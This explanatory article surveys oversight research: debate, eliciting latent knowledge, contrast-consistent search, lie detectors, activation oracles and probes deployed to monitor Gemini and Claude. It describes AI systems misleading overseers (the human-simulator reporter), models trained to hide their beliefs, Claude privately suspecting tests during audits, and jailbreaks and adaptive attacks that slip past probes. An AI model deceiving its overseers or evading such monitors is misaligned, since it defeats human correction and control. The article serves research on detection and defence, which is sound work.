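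In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a cooperative method that includes a weaker judge. Two models with different answers look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, whereas training by debate is meant to work without assuming that the debaters are honest.

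### Adoption

No laboratory appears to have said that it trains a released model by debate. Google DeepMind presents its work on debate as continuing research, so debate is at the research-only level. This work is unusually easy to trace back to the 2018 proposal through the people who worked on it. Irving co-wrote the proposal, both later protocols and the safety-case sketch, and Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on both protocols and on the training experiment.

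One obstacle is that the debate runs took longer to reach peak performance, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The choice of judge is another obstacle. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with weaker AI judges, so they warn against fully automated training.

Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation, because people can't read millions of tokens for every attempt at a task. In their plan, people would design the rules of debate and audit the results, and an AI judge would decide individual debates. The team next aims to try debate on tasks without checkable answers and to stop one of the debaters from exploiting the judge.

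## Searching a model's activations for what it believes

Critics and debaters help people judge a model's answers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is meant for cases where that help is not enough because the model has knowledge that neither people nor their AI assistants can discover. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues assumed that debate and amplification would work, and still found ways for an AI to mislead its overseers. They wanted to use what the network had already computed internally.

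### The reporter

In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a part of the AI called the predictor works out what a plan would do and then produces the camera footage that people judge. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be easy to see. The trainers would then hope that the reporter stays honest about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

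Two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Their answers to "Is the diamond there?" would be:

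| What really happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the camera picture | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, and both reporters give the same answers on those. The reporters therefore have the same training error, and the data don't determine which one gradient descent will find. If people do label a hidden theft, they will probably label it wrongly, and the human simulator will then score better than the honest reporter because it reproduces their mistake.

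### Builders, breakers and a prize

ARC studied the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it could produce a dishonest reporter. The case must be possible but need not be likely. The breaker must also argue that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. ARC set this standard because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

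In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault and try to fool other people. The software might have a hundred flaws, and only the operator knows which one the plan exploits, so the operator can label thefts that observers would miss. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter does well in training but misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

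The builder then gives the operator AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, to discover the missing physics. But gradient descent may learn some facts with much less work than any scientific process would need to explain them. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be far easier to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a solution that added little to the resources needed to train the AI, and within that limit people might never come to understand everything the AI had learned.

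In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples known so far, without solving the problem. ARC found a further counterexample to each main family of proposals, and most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

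Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training penalise answers that jump when the situation has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the vault. ARC objected that the predictor's activations might not change smoothly with the world either. For example, if they encode sentences, inserting "not" would barely change the sentence but would greatly change its meaning.

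Other proposals rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI, most often with guessing the predictor's activations. ARC objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions nobody can check.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding knowledge inside real language models. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels, so mistakes in human labels can't affect it. It uses the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

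1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes much of the difference that comes only from the final word.
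4. Let the probe turn each result into a probability. It gives *p*⁺ as the probability that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ as the probability that the "No" version is true.
5. Adjust the probe by gradient descent to reduce the following error, averaged over all the questions:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it pushes the probe towards a confident answer.

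If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by always outputting 0.5. To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first example the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

A probe that swaps *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ on every question has the same error as the original, so the method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

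CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS missed.

In a smaller experiment that was more relevant to ELK, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, so that a model imitating them would also answer wrongly. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model apparently still represented answers it no longer gave. But the prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

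### Other features that fit the condition

CCS assumes that few features besides truth behave consistently when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do so. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has an error of

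(*h* − *h*)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

This probe gets a perfect score even though it has nothing to do with truth. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the error, extends the result to probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any such probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same error.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many CCS probes had learned to identify the added word perfectly.

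In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and CCS learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt only described Alice's views in general, but nearly half of the probes still learned to predict her answers on the questions where her views mattered.

CCS also made much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction in which the paired activations vary most, so the consistency condition probably contributed little to its results. CCS seems to find whichever feature is most prominent, which in ordinary prompts is often the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The human simulator in the ELK report is an example in which the character is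 the human overseer.

### Models that know better

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can find the truth when a model's answers are wrong. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on the "Alice" prompts and tested whether the probes could find the right answers on the "Bob" prompts.

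The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts each probe recovered:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's errors, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a labelled probe that uses both versions of each question, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, still recovering about 75% of the gap.

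CCS recovered 54% in the harder test, but the figure fell to 15% when CCS trained on all the questions. An unsupervised method is supposed to have the advantage of being able to learn from questions that nobody can answer.

Mallen and colleagues also tried an approach from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which looks for predictions a model produces in an unusual way. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on each new question departed from it. Such a detector can flag a suspect answer without finding the right one. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

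These are the most encouraging results for ELK so far, but Bob's errors follow simple rules and the models had no incentive to conceal their latent knowledge.

A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere also tried to make CCS more reliable. They required the probe to give the same answer when a statement was reworded, and added some labelled examples. On the quirky models, the best settings had an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers. A simpler method, taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, gave 0.63. Requiring consistency under negation, the central idea of CCS, made these averages worse. The team called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

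### Lie detectors

More recent probes mostly use labelled examples and try to detect lies, meaning statements the model believes are false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared three lie detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. One was a probe designed by the safety lab Apollo Research. Another read the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?". The third asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each statement and looked for patterns in the probabilities of its answers.

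In tests on 31 models with up to a trillion weights, all three worked better on more capable models when the researchers instructed the models to lie. Testing models that had *learned* to lie was harder, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it without believing anything. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models in seven earlier collections believed the opposite of what they said.

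They therefore trained 13 models that revealed their beliefs in their written reasoning but denied them in their answers. One believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "allée", the feminine form. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.50.

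| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the models' reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues point out that such tests are always somewhat circular. Researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they can already detect its real belief, so they can't include lies that leave no trace. The team also found an error in how the Apollo probe's released code set its threshold. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but the figure fell to 73.2% after correction.

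Some probes fail because they have learned something that usually accompanies truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They took a model's own beliefs to be the answers it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

Most earlier probes could separate the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones, but the true and false answers also came with different instructions. When both came with the character's instructions, some probes did worse than guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

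In another test, the model was given questions such as 7 + 6 and told to put the answer in square brackets. The probes rated a wrong answer in the right format, [11], and a right answer in the wrong format, (13). All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate [11] as more truthful, and the exception did very badly on other tests. Developers train models to be honest, so an honest answer is usually also an obedient one, and a probe can learn to detect either quality.

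von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on examples where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 with the characters, but they had designed its training data to remove the confusions they already knew about. On another model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for specific confusions almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 with the characters, so there are probably other confusions that they did not identify.

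Part of the difficulty may be how models represent truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models have a range of directions for truth, from general ones to ones specific to a subject, rather than a single direction. If so, a probe trained on geography might fail on medicine. However, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on falsehoods detect sabotage effectively and can catch deception that a model does not put into words. Those probes read six layers instead of one, and Cooney and colleagues had suggested that reading several layers might help.

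### Putting activations into words

A probe answers one fixed question, while the reporter in the ELK proposal was supposed to answer many. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, came closer to the ELK proposal by training copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. Software inserts the activations at marked places in the copy's prompt, and a question in ordinary language follows them. The training used about a million examples with known answers. In many of them, the copy had to give the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

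In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also guessed wrongly much of the time, and it had not been trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations, which is the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

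Oracles need training questions whose answers researchers already know. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. One turns an activation vector *h* into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt vector *ĥ*, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². A text that captures more of the original vector's content should allow a closer match. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

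An experiment with a rhyming couplet suggests that the explanations reflect something the model uses. Before Claude wrote the second line, the explanation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words too. They then converted the original and edited explanations back into activations and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

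Anthropic has used the method in safety audits before releasing models. When it tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never said so. In real conversations, they showed such signs less than 1% of the time. In another exercise, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

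The explanations can also be false. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have no direct way to check a claim about what the model believes. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation vector.

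Anthropic's training objective is very similar to the ELK prize proposal that rewarded a reporter for helping another AI guess the activations, and ARC's objection to that proposal applies here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the text to be readable or to mean what the activations mean. To keep the text readable, they first train both models on ordinary summaries and then apply a drift penalty to the text-writing model, as in RLHF. Samuel Marks, who won an ELK prize for the continuity idea, co-wrote both this work and *Activation Oracles*, but this does not show that ELK prompted either technique.

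### Why ELK remains unsolved

ARC asked for a training method that would work even if an AI knew far more than its overseers. Labelled probes still face this difficulty, because people supply the labels, and a probe could learn either the truth or what people would believe. Experiments on the quirky models could not show which a probe would learn in that situation, because the researchers knew all the right answers.

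CCS searches without labels, but it cannot exclude what people would believe, because that is also consistent under negation. An explanation of the activations that allows a good reconstruction might describe the model's prediction of what people think without making clear that this differs from the model's own knowledge. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out methods that look inside the network, but nobody has found a way guaranteed to identify a model's own beliefs when people can't check the answers.

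A detector could be useful without meeting ARC's standard. Mallen and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to be more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors might help as one of several auditing tools, although they consider high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs well out of reach.

Truth and lie probes appear to be used only in research, although companies use other probes to monitor their products. Anthropic has used its explanations in laboratory testing, as part of its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

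## Probes as monitors in deployed products

Google and Anthropic use probes in commercial products, mostly to detect harmful requests rather than lies. Google DeepMind's published probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that such a probe detects a harmful prompt, which does not mean that the model intends harm.

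Detecting prompts that ask for help with an attack is a much easier problem than ELK or lie detection. An expert can read a prompt and say whether it asks for such help, so developers can get reliable labels.

Probes can also catch some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Nanda's team found that models often represented a request as harmful even when a jailbreak made them comply. The jailbreak only stopped that representation from producing a refusal, so a probe could detect it earlier in the network.

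### Why probes are cheap

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every conversation, which can be expensive. When Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, running costs rose by about 25%. A probe costs much less because it reads activations that the main model computes anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less compute a linear probe needs than a separate classifier. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. If a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, probing all of them takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

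Running a probe takes more resources than its arithmetic alone requires. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead for a probe they built at the company Reflection AI for its Beam model. When the probe shared a chip with the model and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own chip cut the loss to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four.

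Companies also need software that can run probes while a model serves customers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports that existing tools for reading activations were built for offline research and don't work inside the programs that handle live traffic. Khatri released an open-source library meant to work inside them.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that monitor what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and a student might reasonably ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

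The model produces a separate list of activations for each token, and the probe has to combine them into one score *f* for the whole prompt. It then turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*f* + *b*)))

Here *b* is a constant that the probe learns along with its weights. Training reduces the average error across prompts. The error on a single prompt is −ln *p* if the prompt is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. If *f* + *b* is 2, for example, *p* is 0.88, and the error is 0.13 for a harmful prompt and 2.13 for a harmless one. The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 short prompts.

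They compared several ways of combining the tokens. If *s*_j is the score of token *j* and the prompt has *n* tokens, the main options are:

- **Mean:** *f* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*_n) / *n*
- **Attention:** *f* = (*a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*_n *s*_n) / (*a*₁ + … + *a*_n), where the probe learns to give a larger weight *a*_j to tokens that matter more
- **Maximum:** *f* = the largest of *s*₁, …, *s*_n

The attention and maximum probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network. They also calculate several scores in parallel, usually 10 or 20, and add them up.

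A probe that averages its token scores can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that score 4 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the combined score *f* is above 0. With ten harmless tokens around the request, the mean is (40 − 10) / 20 = 1.5, so the probe raises an alarm. If the user adds 980 more harmless tokens, the mean falls to (40 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.95 and the probe misses the request, although the maximum is still 4.

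Attention helps only up to a point. A 1,000-token prompt might contain 10 harmful tokens that score 4 each and 990 harmless tokens that score −1 each. If each harmful token gets 50 times the weight of a harmless one, the prompt's average score is (2,000 − 990) / (500 + 990), or about 0.68, which is still high enough to trigger an alarm. With 100,000 harmless tokens, about a tenth of what Gemini accepts in a prompt, the score falls to about −0.98.

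Using the maximum score has the opposite weakness, because a single harmless token with an unusually high score can cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that computes an attention-weighted average of the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. With equal weights, a run with one score of 5 and nine of −1 averages −0.4 and causes no alarm, while the ten harmful tokens still average 4.

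The researchers tested this on long prompts made mostly of computer code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks contained a harmful request before, after or within the code.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, 20 parallel scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average (chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
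| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Another version of the maximum probe flagged only 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, still far too many for a product. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much computation. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at designs based on a maximum.

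Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates from nine sets of test prompts to compare the methods overall. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real users are harmless. The combined error was 6.2% for the mean probe, 2.6% for the chosen probe and 2.0% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

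A probe and a language model work better together, in a cascade. The system treats prompts with very low probe scores as harmless and those with very high scores as harmful, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone. A cascade could also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

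Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This puts probes at the highest adoption level. The error rates come from test sets, though, and may differ on real traffic.

### Probes in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's probes grew out of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. Claude models write the training examples for these classifiers, following written rules about what Claude may help with. The classifiers blocked most jailbreaks but were expensive to run.

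In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether probes could do the job of a separate classifier. They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Mean probes did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. A better probe kept a running average, which moved halfway towards the new score at each token, and used the highest value as its result. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

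A probe of this type tested by Google DeepMind missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A design that works for biological weapons may need substantial changes for cybersecurity, where harmless requests look much more like harmful ones.

Anthropic also found that a cheap first stage could cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold. For example, a probe might cost 0.1% as much to run as the main model, and a strong classifier as much as the main model. If the probe passes 5% of harmless traffic to the classifier, monitoring that traffic adds 5.1% to the cost of running the main model, compared with 100% if the classifier checks everything.

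The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* applies this idea to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checks every conversation as Claude writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the conversation. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

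Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge each token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm during the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could give the opening a low score without a large penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not decide the result.

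Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

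Anthropic later extended the approach to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag potential misuse as Claude generates answers.

### False alarms on new kinds of prompt

A probe can learn the typical wording of harmful requests instead of the harm itself. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested for this in four open models with about 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person. The probes separated safe from unsafe prompts much better than a classifier that had only the text.

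The probes' advantage shrank on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, and almost disappeared for one model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so testing only on everyday requests would not have revealed the problem.

The thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Developers therefore need to recalibrate a probe for each new kind of traffic, using labelled examples from that traffic.

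These were simple probes with little training data, and probes in products may do considerably better. Google DeepMind's chosen probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled passages, and it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. They still named accuracy as one of three problems that keep probes from wide adoption, along with the cost of running them and the difficulty of pinpointing where in a conversation the harm occurs.

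Tsatsos also found that probes trained on a base model worked about as well on later models built from it, so a company may not need a new probe for every update.

### Determined attackers

The tests above mostly used fixed sets of prompts, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests as parts of stories. The chosen probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

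Anthropic's results were more encouraging. People spent more than 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break its system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. But the test covered the whole system, including the second classifier, so it doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks alone.

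Alfano and colleagues' probe would have cut the success rate of a set of recorded attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking system had never faced the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid it. The probe also missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

### How much the products owe to ELK

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, five years before ARC's ELK report, to find out what information a simple classifier could read from each layer of a network. Nanda calls probes "a very old technique" that came well before mechanistic interpretability.

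The papers behind the products give ELK little credit. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to Alain and Bengio, and the use of probes as safety monitors to 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues. They cite neither ARC's report nor the paper by Burns and colleagues that introduced CCS. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites Burns and colleagues only in a list of five works on probes that begins with Alain and Bengio. *Beyond Linear Probes*, by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), also credits the basic method to Alain and Bengio, and mentions Burns and colleagues as an example of using it to monitor truthfulness.

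Google and Anthropic also had a different motive. They wanted an inexpensive way to stop customers from misusing a model, and they could label harmful requests without solving ARC's problem. Their training data came from cybersecurity experts and synthetic conversations, not from research on truth or lies. The improvements that made probes practical, such as better handling of long prompts, also came from product needs.

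The strongest link between these products and earlier research on truth and deception is the people who worked on both. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Gemini paper, and Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, had worked with Farquhar and Varma on the 2023 study that exposed the weaknesses of CCS. Bilal Chughtai, who also co-wrote the Gemini paper, had helped develop Apollo Research's deception probe. The earlier research therefore gave some of the people behind these products experience with probes, and it probably helped keep safety researchers interested in the technique.

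This link to an alignment programme is much weaker than RLHF's. The link to mechanistic interpretability is somewhat stronger. Nanda, who leads that research at Google DeepMind, advised the Gemini project, and Anthropic says that its probes build on its interpretability research. But neither programme invented the linear probe, and a company that needed a monitor that used little compute could have taken the idea directly from the 2016 paper.

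## How sparse autoencoders take activations apart

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for finding every property a network represents, including ones nobody thought to look for. Reverse engineering a whole network requires this, and a linear probe can't do it because it finds only the property a researcher trained it to find.

### Features and circuits

Olah and colleagues also claimed in 2020 that a network's weights connect its features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the second claim, although they had found neurons that detect curves in four image networks.

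One circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars. A neuron becomes active when earlier neurons find windows at the top of an area and wheels at the bottom. Researchers also set the weights for the network's curve detectors by hand, following their own explanation of the circuit, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Explaining every part of a network this well would mean reverse engineering it completely.

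Many neurons were harder to explain. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they have several unrelated meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 relationships.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has numbers to store them in. The features' directions then have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks that compress a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then try to recover it:

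*h* = *Wx*

*y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights whose columns are the features' directions, and *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make *y* as close to *x* as possible.

Suppose there are three features but *h* has only two numbers. The network can space the three directions evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then *h* = (1, 0). Multiplying *h* by each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three feature strengths from two numbers.

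This works only if the features are rarely active together. If the first two are both active, *h* is (0.5, 0.87) and the network recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. If all three are active, they cancel out and *h* is (0, 0). But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the extra feature may be worth the occasional error.

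Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the intermediate case as a partial representation, in which directions overlap but some features are missing.

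A space with *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with a few thousand numbers in a large network could therefore hold a very large number of features with little interference.

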